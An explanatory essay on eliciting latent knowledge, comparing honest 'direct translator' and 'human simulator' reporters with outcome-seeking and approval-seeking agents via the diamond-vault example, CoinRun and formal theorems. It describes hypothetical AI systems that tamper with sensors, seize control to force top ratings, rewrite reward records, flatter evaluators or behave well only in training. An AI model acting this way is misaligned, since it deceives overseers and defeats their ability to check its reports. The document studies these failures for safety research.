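# Direct translators and human simulators compared with outcome-seeking and approval-seeking goals

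## What are the two reporters and the two goals being compared?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world when the people asking cannot check the answer themselves. Developers train such a system on questions that humans can answer, adjusting it until its answers match the human ones. The difficulty is that the answers will match whether the model is a direct translator, which answers according to the facts, or a human simulator, which answers according to what a human would believe the facts to be.

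A similar worry applies to AI agents, which are systems that choose actions. If developers reward an agent for guarding something valuable, the agent's goal may be to keep the thing safe, or it may be to have its trainers think the thing is safe. Several writers have treated the two reporters and the two goals as one problem in two settings. Whether they are right depends on exactly what each of the four is, which is easiest to explain with a single example.

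### The diamond in the vault

The usual example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced it in a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of making powerful AI systems safe. The vault's owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner has an AI system control them.

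The core of that system is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might perform, and forecasts what the camera will show next. Humans judge some of these forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast video scores well.

Many of the sequences are far too complicated for a human to follow. Some end in a video of the diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is there. Others end in the same video because a fake has replaced it or somebody has interfered with the camera. The search scores only the video, so it doesn't favor the first kind. Extra cameras would help for a time, and Christiano and colleagues don't object to them. But they want a method that still works when the system is much better at finding tricks than its owner is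 at blocking them, and they dislike the idea of an owner having to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

Their alternative starts from the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has covered the lens with a picture, then its computation must represent the picture somewhere. The diamond's real location is a latent variable, meaning that the owner cannot observe it directly. The system can infer it without having better sensors than the owner. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a drone that streams its laser range-finder data to a human operator. Both receive the same points, but the operator cannot interpret them, while the drone can infer the shape of the objects ahead.

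ARC therefore adds a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The training questions come from easy situations, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious to the people writing the labels. If the reporter also answers correctly in hard situations, the owner only needs to ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is "no", the owner can reject the plan even if nobody understands how the tampering worked.

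*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The two reporters handle that mapping differently.

### One video, two answers

To make the difference exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, with probabilities describing that dependence. Real neural networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor could work this way, and that a training method meant to work in the worst case must handle this possibility.

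Suppose a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and leaves with the diamond, a scenario from Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). The predictor receives the vault's planned actions and the footage from before the theft. Given these, it computes probabilities for everything else in its net, including what is in front of the lens and where the diamond is at each moment. It uses those probabilities to predict the second half of the video, which shows a diamond on a pedestal. The owner asks whether the diamond is still in the vault.

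The direct translator reads the predictor's variables about the room, which may look nothing like human concepts. In ARC's illustration, the predictor has one variable for every point in space, recording what occupies that point. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The translator loops over the points to find the diamond, checks which of the human options covers that point, and sets the human variable to "Inside a robber's pack". It then answers as a person with that belief would, so the owner reads "No".

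The human simulator takes only the first half of the video, the action sequence and the forecast second half from the predictor, and it draws inferences from them as the human would. A person who sees normal footage of a diamond and a list of actions they cannot follow will most likely conclude that nothing has happened. So the simulator sets the same human variable to "Inside the SmartVault", and the owner reads "Yes". The predictor's variables for the photograph and the thief's bag affect this answer only through the footage they helped to forecast.

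Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as filling in the human's net with what the human *should* believe, and the human simulator as filling it in with what the human *would* believe after seeing that video and those actions.

Christiano had written down a close relative of the simulator earlier in 2021, in the post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let *s* be a possible history of the world as the human conceives of it, *O(s)* what the human would observe if that history were the real one, *ω* the actual observations and *q* the question. An idealised human then answers by the rule

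HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *O(s)* = *ω*)).

The inner term is the probability that the human gives to each history after seeing *ω*. The function Answer turns a set of such probabilities into a sentence. For the footage of the taped photograph, nearly all the probability falls on histories in which the diamond sat still, so Answer returns "Yes". A direct translator can use the same Answer function, but with probabilities translated from the predictor's state as the second argument. Both reporters can therefore have the same command of human language and the same understanding of "on the pedestal", so misunderstanding the question does not explain the human simulator's wrong answer.

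The labels need not come from a person. If the owner had produced them with a program that searches footage for diamond-shaped objects, the corresponding bad reporter would predict the program's verdict. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for any reporter that always answers with its evaluator's best guess.

### The same vault as an agent

A reporter answers questions but doesn't control anything in the vault. In ARC's original design, the search procedure chooses the actions, and the engineers wrote its objective, which is to find actions whose predicted videos humans will like. So the question of which goal a system has learned comes up only if a single trained agent replaces the search.

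The Astral Codex Ten essay describes an AI trained to guard a diamond through millions of simulated burglaries. After each one, a human looks at the camera image and presses a reward lever if the diamond is visible and a punishment lever if it has gone. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, which produces a capable guard, but nobody specified its goal, if it has one.

An outcome goal is about a state of the world, in this case that the diamond is safe. A signal goal is about the measurement or judgement that the training process used. An approval-seeking goal is a signal goal whose signal is a human's favourable judgement, in this case that the human judges the diamond to be safe. An agent with the outcome goal stops the thief with the photograph, but an agent with the approval-seeking goal has no reason to stop him and might tape up a photograph itself if that were easier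 than guarding the room.

Training selects agents by reward, but the resulting agent can have some other goal that happened to earn reward. Alexander's claim that such an AI "was never a thief-stopping machine" and was always a machine for getting reward is therefore too strong as a statement about the agent's goal. He later says that a perfectly careful training run leads only "maybe" to the goal of convincing humans, and that possibility is enough for the comparison with reporters.

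"The signal" is also several things. Light from the pedestal produces an image, the image produces a belief in the human who looks at it, the human expresses the belief as a rating, and a computer stores the rating as a number. On an ordinary day all four agree with each other and with the diamond. An agent could have a goal about any one of them, and the goals differ in what would satisfy them:

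- **The camera image.** The taped photograph is enough, even if no human ever looks at the screen.
- **The human's belief.** The photograph is no longer enough if the owner sends a guard to look. Christiano and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the vault incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.
- **The rating.** Belief drops out. ARC's example is Cakey, an imaginary baking AI that earns a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious each cake is. Once it is clever enough, Cakey stages a coup and forces everybody to rate its cakes 10 for ever, whatever they taste like.
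- **The stored number.** Even the raters drop out. ARC's report imagines machines that rewrite the world's datacenters so that they record maximal reward.

The human simulator corresponds to the second of these, and to a rating that the human gives sincerely. It computes the conclusion that a person would draw. A goal about the camera image doesn't match, because the image is an input to that computation. A rating given under duress comes after that step and isn't a conclusion that anybody has drawn, and the number on the disk comes later still. Friedl and colleagues distinguish the steps similarly in their diagram of the training set-up, which has separate variables for the truth, the evaluation and the reward. The evaluation simulator tracks the evaluation variable.

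| | Depends on the diamond | Depends on the human's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporter** | Direct translator: answers from what the predictor represents about the diamond | Human simulator: answers with what a human would conclude from the video and the actions |
| **Agent** | Outcome goal: the diamond is safe | Approval-seeking goal: a human judges that the diamond is safe |
| **With the photograph over the lens** | The reporter answers "No"; the agent stops the thief | The reporter answers "Yes"; the agent has no reason to act |

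### Where the comparison comes from

The distinction between the two goals is older than the one between the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues cite a large earlier literature on sensor tampering and on wireheading, in which a system interferes with its own reward. They also cite research on "environment goals", which are reward functions that depend on the environment itself instead of on observations of it. The earlier work closest to the human simulator is Eliezer Yudkowsky's discussion "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", which they think contains essentially the same counterexample.

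Christiano arrived at the two reporters through a simpler proposal, which he set out in 2021 in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. The proposal is to train one AI both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world, using as training data only questions that humans can reliably answer. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, the "intended policy" is to mention the merger when asked. The "instrumental policy" instead games the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Predicting what a human would answer is one way of doing that, so the human simulator is a special case of the instrumental policy. A summary posted under the essay, written for the Alignment Newsletter, relates this to physical behaviour with the example of a robot hand that only looked as if it was grasping an object. The example shows that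 behaviour can look right without being right in practice, though it tells us little about what goal, if any, the robot had.

ARC's report, published in December of that year, briefly made the link to goals explicit. ARC expected techniques for ELK to help against deceptive alignment, where an agent behaves well in training but pursues something else once it is in use, because both problems require a way to prefer an honest policy over another that scores equally well.

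Alexander's July 2022 essay set the two pairs side by side for a general readership. He begins with a language model and the rules "tell the truth" and "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth". He then makes the same argument about the vault, asking whether "good" has come to mean that the diamond is safe or that humans think it is safe.

Three months later, DeepMind published a similar contrast between goals. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) is about goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It imagines an intended model, which does what its designers want, and a deceptive model, which has some undesired goal and knows that its designers will penalise it if they notice. The two behave identically in training. The deceptive model's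 goal could be anything, and it seeks approval only as a means to that goal, whereas an approval-seeking agent wants the favourable judgement for its own sake. Christiano had already drawn this distinction in his 2021 post, where he had in mind models "intrinsically motivated" to game the loss, rather than models that game it to gain influence.

The DeepMind work also suggests that the two goals are not the only candidates. In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers swapped the expert for one that took the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe that its reward had turned negative. Its behaviour therefore fitted neither the intended outcome nor the reward signal. Similarly, a reporter may be neither a direct translator nor a human simulator. Alexander suggests that a model trained on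 true and false answers might learn to give whatever answer would be top-voted on Quora, a question-and-answer site.

The terms are still in use, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which trains language models under several standards of oversight. Friedl and colleagues (2026) give the most formal version of the comparison. They model each answer as a decision scored by a utility function, prove a general result about goal misgeneralisation, and derive their result about the evaluation simulator from it. In their account, the bad reporter is therefore one instance of an agent with the wrong goal. They say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, but the language of goals comes from their choice to model answers as decisions.

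## Why do the same labels fit both members of each pair?

Suppose the vault's owner trains a reporter on 1,000 situations and asks in each one whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. These situations are easy, with a weak AI running the vault, and the owner labels them all correctly. The owner then uses the reporter in 1,000 new situations, with a stronger AI running the vault. The owner would judge 950 of these correctly too. In the other 50, the diamond is gone, and no human could detect the tampering from the video and the list of actions.

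The direct translator makes no errors in training, provided that the predictor has located the diamond correctly. The human simulator also makes no errors, because the owner's conclusion is right in all 1,000 situations. In the new situations, the translator again makes no errors, but the simulator makes 50, each time answering "Yes" when the diamond is missing.

| | Errors in training | Errors afterwards, against the facts | Errors afterwards, against the owner's judgement |
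|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct translator** | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| **Human simulator** | 0 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

For the new situations, the owner could fill in only the last column. If the owner labelled them as before and then scored both reporters, they would give the simulator a perfect score and mark the translator wrong on exactly the 50 answers that mattered most.

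To put the condition in symbols, take an input *x*, consisting of a video, a list of actions and a question. Let *T(x)* be the true answer and *H(x)* the answer that the human gives. The translator outputs *T(x)*, the simulator outputs *H(x)*, and the label is *H(x)*. Both reporters fit a training set *S* perfectly if

*T(x)* = *H(x)* for every *x* in *S*.

The two reporters give different answers in use if *T(x)* ≠ *H(x)* for some *x* outside *S*. Christiano and colleagues point out that the two still have identical loss, and that it isn't obvious which one gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the network step by step) would find.

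More labels of the same kind don't break the tie, even if the owner goes from 1,000 correctly judged situations to a million. The simulator outputs the label, so its error is zero on any training set. The translator's error is the number of inputs on which *T* and *H* differ, so it can at best tie. The owner could separate the two only with an input on which they give different answers, but on every such input the human's label is wrong and counts against the translator.

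The owner can improve *H*, for instance by staging some thefts and using that inside knowledge to label the footage. This would rule out a simulator of somebody who has seen only the footage, but not a simulator of the better-informed labeller, who will also miss some things.

The same count works for the outcome-seeking and approval-seeking goals. Suppose a trained agent guards the vault through 1,000 simulated burglaries, and a human judges the result of each. An agent with the outcome-seeking goal guards the diamond every time and gets full reward. An agent with the approval-seeking goal does the same, as long as guarding the diamond is the only way to get a favourable judgement. This condition requires more of the human than the reporter's case does. A reporter answers questions about situations that have already happened, so the human only has to be right about those 1,000 situations.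 An agent chooses among actions, so the human would also have to be right about what the other available actions would have led to. If the agents could easily fake the footage undetected in even one burglary, they could behave differently there and both still get full reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers demonstrated a tie of this kind in a computer game some years before anyone proved a theorem about it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

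The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Their behaviour fitted the goal of moving right better than the goal of getting the coin, though not perfectly, since they missed the coin somewhat less often than a player who couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023) puts the difference at 3.63% for its own standard agent, and suggests that this may be only because the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

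"Move right" was also only one of the goals that fit the training levels. The agents might have been heading for a tall wall that faces left, and Langosco and colleagues ran further tests before settling on "move right".

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level then collected coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels, without any information about reward there, and came to pursue the coin.

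CoinRun is often the first example people meet of an agent with the wrong goal. The two goals it contrasts, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, are both outcomes because each is a state of the game's world. A signal goal would be something like raising the score by any means. The game adds points exactly when the player touches the coin, so no level in the experiment separated the score from the coin. An agent that ran past the coin also got no points, so it is a poor example of an agent that cares about its reward.

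The difference also explains why the remedy worked. The game calculates the reward from the coin's actual position, so the reward is still correct in a level that separates the coin from the wall. A few well-chosen levels can therefore determine what a CoinRun agent learns. The vault's owner has no program that calculates correct labels for the 50 tampered situations, so the direct translator can at best fit the owner's labels as well as the human simulator does.

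### A lemma about goals

In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved in general how such ties can lead to the wrong goal, then applied the proof to reporters. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets that have chance nodes for facts about the world and also have decision nodes for the agent's choices and utility nodes for what counts as success. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, had used these diagrams to determine from the graph which variables an agent has an incentive to observe and which to control.

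In the vault example, the chance node *Y* is the diamond's location, and another chance node is the video. The decision *D* is the agent's answer, and *E* is the answer the evaluator judges correct. The utility depends on *D* and *E*. A policy sets the probability of each answer given what the agent observes, and an optimal policy has the highest expected utility.

The chance nodes can behave in different ways, which Friedl and colleagues call distributions. The thieves are clumsy in one distribution and carry photographs of the diamond in another. An agent, in their sense, is a rule that supplies a policy for every distribution. It is "robustly capable" on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on each of them. They then need three definitions, which CoinRun illustrates well:

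- **Goal-environment ambiguity.** Training is ambiguous between two utility functions, *U* and *U′*, if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. With the coin always at the end, running to the end is best for somebody who wants the coin and for somebody who wants to reach the end.
- **Substantial divergence.** *U′* substantially diverges from *U* if, on some distribution, every policy that is best for *U′* is very bad by the standard of *U*. Placing the coin at random gives such a distribution.
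- **Goal misgeneralisation.** An agent misgeneralises if it is robustly capable in training by the training objective, and then, on new distributions, is robustly capable by some other utility function while doing very badly by the training objective. The second half of the definition rules out agents that simply stop working.

Lemma 1 combines them. Suppose that a training method may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions according to *U*. Suppose also that training is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *U′*. Then the method may output an agent that misgeneralises. The proof constructs one:

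1. Take an agent whose policy is optimal for *U′* on every distribution, inside and outside training.
2. On each training distribution, ambiguity makes its policy optimal for *U* as well. The agent is therefore robustly capable in training according to *U*, so the method may output it.
3. Substantial divergence supplies a distribution on which the agent's policy is very bad by the standard of *U*. By step 2 this cannot be a training distribution. The agent pursues *U′* competently there, so it misgeneralises.

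The argument holds regardless of what the two utility functions are about. The lemma therefore applies to the vault's guard when *U* is "the diamond is safe" and *U′* is "a human judges the diamond to be safe", subject to the proviso about what the human can judge.

### The theorem about reports

Theorem 5.2 is the corresponding result for a system that answers questions. The training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make some on another distribution, and the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents. Then the method may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. (If the training labels themselves contain predictable mistakes, a companion result, Theorem 5.1, is stronger and leaves no tie at all.)

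In the proof, let *y\** be the most probable value of *Y* given everything the agent observes, and let *y*<sub>E</sub> be the evaluator's most probable verdict given the same observations. In the example of the photograph taped over the lens, *y\** is "gone" and *y*<sub>E</sub> is "on the pedestal". The utility function *U* equals 1 if the answer is *y\**, and *U′* equals 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's verdict. Both are otherwise 0.

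1. On the training distributions *y\** and *y*<sub>E</sub> are always the same, because the evaluator makes no mistakes. The same answers are therefore best for both utility functions, which is goal-environment ambiguity.
2. On the new distribution there is a question for which *y\** and *y*<sub>E</sub> differ. Answering *y\** earns 1 from *U* and 0 from *U′*, and answering *y*<sub>E</sub> earns the reverse, so the functions diverge.
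3. Lemma 1 now applies. The agent that it constructs is optimal for *U′* everywhere, which makes it the evaluation simulator.

In step 1, "no mistakes" requires only that the two best guesses agree, so an evaluator who occasionally presses the wrong key at random still meets this requirement. The condition *T(x)* = *H(x)* for every training input is therefore stricter than the theorem requires.

Step 2, however, has a small gap. Substantial divergence means doing very badly on average, and one disputed question doesn't guarantee that. In the mixed batch of 1,000 new situations, the simulator still earns 950 points out of 1,000 from *U*. But the definition requires only some distribution on which the simulator does very badly, and changing the chance variables can produce one. If every thief tampers undetectably, the simulator earns nothing from *U* and the translator earns full marks.

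The result about reports thus follows from a lemma about goals, with the direct translator in place of the agent optimal for *U* and the human simulator in place of the agent optimal for *U′*. Under the assumptions of Friedl and colleagues, the choice between reporters is a special case of the choice between goals.

There is a wrinkle in how they get from one to the other. In the main text, the training utility *U* rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess. In the proof, *U* is the utility function that rewards the truth, and agreement with the evaluator has become the rival function. Lemma 1 uses *U* for the training objective. So it isn't clear which agent has misgeneralised, and the answer depends on the standard:

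- If the standard is the specified objective, which is what the developers actually rewarded, the simulator satisfies it everywhere. The honest agent departs from it in the 50 tampered situations, so by the letter of the definition the honest agent is the one that misgeneralises.
- If the standard is the intended objective, which is what the developers wanted, the simulator misgeneralises.

The existence result holds either way. Ambiguity is symmetrical, and in the disputed cases each utility function gives nothing to the answer that the other rewards, so training may produce either agent. But we can call the simulator's behaviour a failure to generalise only by appealing to the intended objective. This problem doesn't arise in CoinRun because the reward was for getting the coin, which is also what the researchers wanted. An agent that ran past the coin scored badly on the test levels, whereas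 a simulator that answered "Yes" about 50 missing diamonds would still get full marks from the owner.

### How much the premises carry

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either of them. Indifference therefore depends partly on what the developers know. If they could prove that their algorithm always finds the translator, the theorem would no longer apply to them, even though the labels would fit both reporters as well as before. If training may output any capable agent, the proof only has to show that the simulator is capable. The abstract describes the result as covering every feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, but the theorem also requires indifference.

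Real training methods do favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues conclude that whether an agent learns the wrong goal depends mostly on these inductive biases. One of their maze experiments shows how strong the biases can be. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The training data gave no reason to favour colour over shape, yet the agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

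The phrase "may output" in the theorem does not specify how likely training is to produce the simulator. The theorem would be equally true if this happened once in a million runs or in every run but one. It rules out certainty that training will produce an honest agent when the labels are the developers' only grounds for expecting honesty. That matters a good deal to someone who wants a guarantee, but it is much less informative for someone estimating the risk from a particular training run.

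Another premise is that the agent and the developers share one set of variables. This premise fails for ARC's imagined predictor, which has no variable for the diamond's location. Friedl and colleagues give the agent the variable *Y*. The agent can be wrong about how the variables affect one another, but it can't lack one that the owner has. They acknowledge that this leaves out ontology mismatch, where the model's concepts don't line up with human ones.

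Without the premise, the simulator would still fit the labels as well, since it only has to predict what the human would conclude. An honest answer would be harder to define. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world. They also restrict the questions to the values of variables, so their proof doesn't cover questions about what caused what.

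The paper's formula for the evaluator's best guess assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, which the paper calls "overly optimistic". Such an evaluator makes mistakes only because it sees too little. The proof therefore doesn't depend on confused or careless labellers, and the human simulator would fit even a very good labeller's labels.

### Two attempts to change what the labels teach

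The closest thing to a reply to Friedl and colleagues appeared a month later, and Ward co-wrote both papers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Scientist AI, a system that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. Friedl and colleagues name an earlier version of this design as an example of the non-agentic systems their results cover.

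Bengio and colleagues would change what a label means. Their training data distinguishes "the owner said that the diamond is on the pedestal" from "the diamond is on the pedestal." Most human testimony is recorded in the first form, so the system has to explain why the owner said it but doesn't have to agree. Whenever somebody asserts a claim, a component called the Explainer must also propose the claim's truth as a possible hidden cause of the assertion. The owner can later ask directly whether the diamond is on the pedestal. A human simulator's "Yes" would then be a good prediction of what a person would say, but it would not answer the owner's question.

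This removes one premise of the theorem, since training no longer rewards the system for matching the evaluator's verdict on the question asked, but it may not remove the tie. A system might interpret "the diamond is on the pedestal" as standing for whatever makes owners say so, and explain their recorded statements just as well. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the factual reading because one fact can explain what many different sources say, which makes it a more compact explanation. They have not proved this, and they say that experiments must validate it. They also give requirements for the step that separates testimony from fact, but no finished algorithm. They concede that the design only partly meets the ELK challenge, because a model could hold beliefs that it cannot put into words.

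*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports small experiments with another approach: telling the model during training how reliable each evaluator is and then, in use, describing a better evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward favoured agreement with the user to varying degrees, which the prompt stated. When the researchers described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The model learned to use the descriptions in six of the nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

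The result is encouraging, but the task was easier than the owner's in an important respect. Under the basic reward formula, the less suggestible evaluators in training already gave a higher reward for correctly rejecting a wrong sum than for accepting it. The model had therefore seen cases in which accuracy and agreement conflicted and accuracy was rewarded more. The owner has no evaluator who could provide such a case for the 50 tampered situations.

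## What happens when the labels contain mistakes?

Suppose the vault's owner labelled 10 of the 1,000 training situations wrongly. In all 10, the evening sun shone into the camera and the glare made an empty pedestal look occupied, so the owner wrote "Yes" although the diamond was gone. The direct translator answers "No" in these situations, and the owner marks it wrong 10 times. The human simulator answers "Yes" and matches every label, as before. The two reporters used to tie, but the human simulator now fits the labels better.

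Random mistakes don't have this effect. Suppose instead that the owner judged every situation correctly but pressed the wrong key 10 times. Nothing in the video or the list of actions shows when a slip will happen, so the owner's most likely answer in each situation is still the true one. A simulator that gives the most likely answer therefore gives the same answers as the translator, and both differ from the same 10 labels. A large network could memorise the 10 slips, but that wouldn't help it predict the next one.

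| Training labels | Direct translator's errors against the labels | Human simulator's errors against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| **All correct** | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| **10 wrong because of glare** | 10 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| **10 wrong because of slips at the keyboard** | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |

### When a mistake is learnable

Friedl and colleagues call mistakes like the first kind learnable and mistakes like the second kind noisy. As before, let *Y* be the diamond's location and *E* the evaluator's verdict, and let *o* stand for everything the agent observes when it answers. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, on some training distribution, there is a question for which

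the most probable value of *E* given *o* ≠ the most probable value of *Y* given *o*.

The best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from the best guess about what is true. An evaluator who always knows the truth can't make the mistakes that cause this difference.

This definition is narrower than the everyday idea of a systematic error. Suppose the agent can tell, despite the glare, that the diamond is gone. If glare fools the owner 60% of the time, the owner will most likely say "Yes", and the mistake is learnable. If glare fools the owner only 30% of the time, the owner will most likely say "No", and the agent does best by telling the truth, even if it knows that the owner is less reliable in the evening.

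That tolerance comes from the scoring rule, under which the agent gives a single answer and earns 1 or 0. Developers often train a model to assign probabilities to the possible labels instead, and penalise it for giving a low probability to the label the human chose. Under that rule the 30% matters, because a reporter that gives "Yes" a probability of 30% will score better than one that is almost certain of "No". Christiano and colleagues argue similarly, in an appendix on data errors, that if a model learns to predict human answers, any arbitrariness in those answers lets the human simulator achieve a lower loss.

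Whether a mistake is learnable also depends on what the agent can see. For example, an owner might be so tired that they answer "Yes" to everything in the last ten minutes of a shift. The resulting mistakes look random to a reporter that sees only the footage, but they are predictable if the footage has a time stamp. Capability presumably matters too, since a stronger model could find patterns in mistakes that look random to a weaker one. The definition leaves this out because it uses the true probabilities, which assumes the agent already knows them.

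### What the theorem proves

Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is the evaluation simulator. Theorem 5.2 established only that training may produce the simulator. The proof of Theorem 5.1 is short:

1. Take a question on which the evaluator makes a learnable mistake. Let *y\** be the most probable truth and *y*<sub>E</sub> the most probable verdict. With glare on the lens, *y\** is "gone" and *y*<sub>E</sub> is "on the pedestal".
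2. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise, so *y*<sub>E</sub> has the highest expected utility.
3. A robustly capable agent follows an optimal policy, so it answers *y*<sub>E</sub>.
4. An agent this capable has an accurate model of the world, so it believes *y\**. Its answer differs from its belief, which makes the answer dishonest.

Step 4 relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They proved that an agent that performs well under enough changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. The theorem applies when the agent's decision affects nothing except its own score, which is true of a reporter that only answers questions but not of an agent that guards the vault.

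Step 4 is also the least secure step of the proof. The formal statement of Theorem 5.1 requires capability only on a training distribution, whereas Richens and Everitt assume capability across a wide range of changes. An agent that does well only in training could have learned the owner's mistake and believe that a pedestal behind glare is occupied. Its wrong answer would then be honest, and the remedy would be different, since the agent would have no better knowledge to elicit.

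The 10 labels also don't establish that the agent "is the evaluation simulator". A reporter that translates directly, except that it says "Yes" whenever there is glare, would match all 1,000 labels too. In the 50 later situations with undetectable tampering, it would correctly report that the diamond was missing, provided there was no glare. One exception is enough when the mistakes have a single cause. If the 10 mistakes had 10 different causes, the list of exceptions would start to resemble a model of the owner. The theorem arrives at the full simulator because it applies to an agent that is optimal by the training utility on every distribution, including ones it never met in training.

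Finally, Friedl and colleagues assume that agents make optimal use of their models of the world, so predicting the evaluator requires no extra resources. Real networks have limited capacity, and people can be hard to predict. A simulator that mispredicted the owner 20 times in 1,000 would fit the labels worse than the translator, which disagrees with only 10 of them. The theorem therefore doesn't establish what an ordinary network will learn from labels that are 99% correct. That depends partly on whether modelling the labeller improves the fit enough to justify the capacity it uses.

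### How many mistakes are too many?

ARC's appendix starts from the same problem. Christiano and colleagues write that the basic method needs zero systematic error "in some sense", because the human simulator could copy any such error and get a lower loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky had treated this as the core obstacle for sufficiently powerful AI. He argued that the best possible predictor of the labels will always take the labeller into account.

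Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treated data errors as a secondary problem. The basic method could produce the human simulator even from perfect labels, so it needed changing anyway. They also expected that a training method that favoured the honest reporter when the labels were perfect would still favour it when the labels were very slightly wrong. It therefore made sense to first find out how much error such a method could tolerate, and then worry about the labels. They also thought several remedies for imperfect labels were promising.

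One remedy is to have the system generate an alternative to each answer, and have the human penalise the original only if it is unambiguously worse. Unlike a demand for exact imitation, this doesn't penalise an honest answer for differing from a labeller's habits of phrasing or arbitrary choices. But most predictions are never unambiguously worse than the alternative. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance hasn't clearly done worse than one that gave it 90%. Christiano and colleagues think developers could get around this, for instance by drawing many samples from the model to estimate its probabilities.

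For cases where the human is confident but wrong, as with the glare, Christiano and colleagues suggest training a second AI as a critic that points out how the human might be mistaken. If the critic mentions the sun, the owner can leave the question blank, which doesn't count against the translator. The owner would still need a reasonable number of confident labels, with perhaps one error in a billion. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this extraordinary when somebody is highlighting possible errors, though it is a very demanding standard for human judgement. They also concede that a sufficiently sophisticated critic might make a person doubt anything. They assume some technique that prevents this, such as a debate between AI systems, so the remedy depends on progress on a closely related problem.

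Developers can also widen the margin by needing fewer labels. If 10,000 labels are enough to train the honest reporter, developers can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, since a full set of labels will then probably contain no errors. Similarly, an owner who needed 1,000 labels would want an error rate well below 1 in 1,000, and the glare produces errors at ten times that rate. But some ways of learning from fewer labels could favour the simulator, especially if the reporter shares machinery with a predictor that already models people. In the hardest cases, the honest reporter is also complicated and may need a lot of data.

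The last proposal is to look for influential outliers. Developers could collect situations in which the two reporters disagree, estimate which training labels most affect the answers there, and then check or discard those labels. If training would have produced the translator without the 10 glare labels, those labels should stand out. But if training would have produced the simulator anyway, removing them would not change the result. The proposal therefore works only if something else already favours the translator, which is the situation Christiano and colleagues recommend it for.

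### Rewards for results that only look good

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote ARC's report, made the corresponding argument about goals in 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures* on Cold Takes. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research on a computer. Alex first learns to predict and imitate, then practises many tasks for reward, much of it from human judgements. Cotra assumes Magma makes only the obvious safety efforts. She argues that a model this capable would come to understand its training very well, including the psychology of the people who score it.

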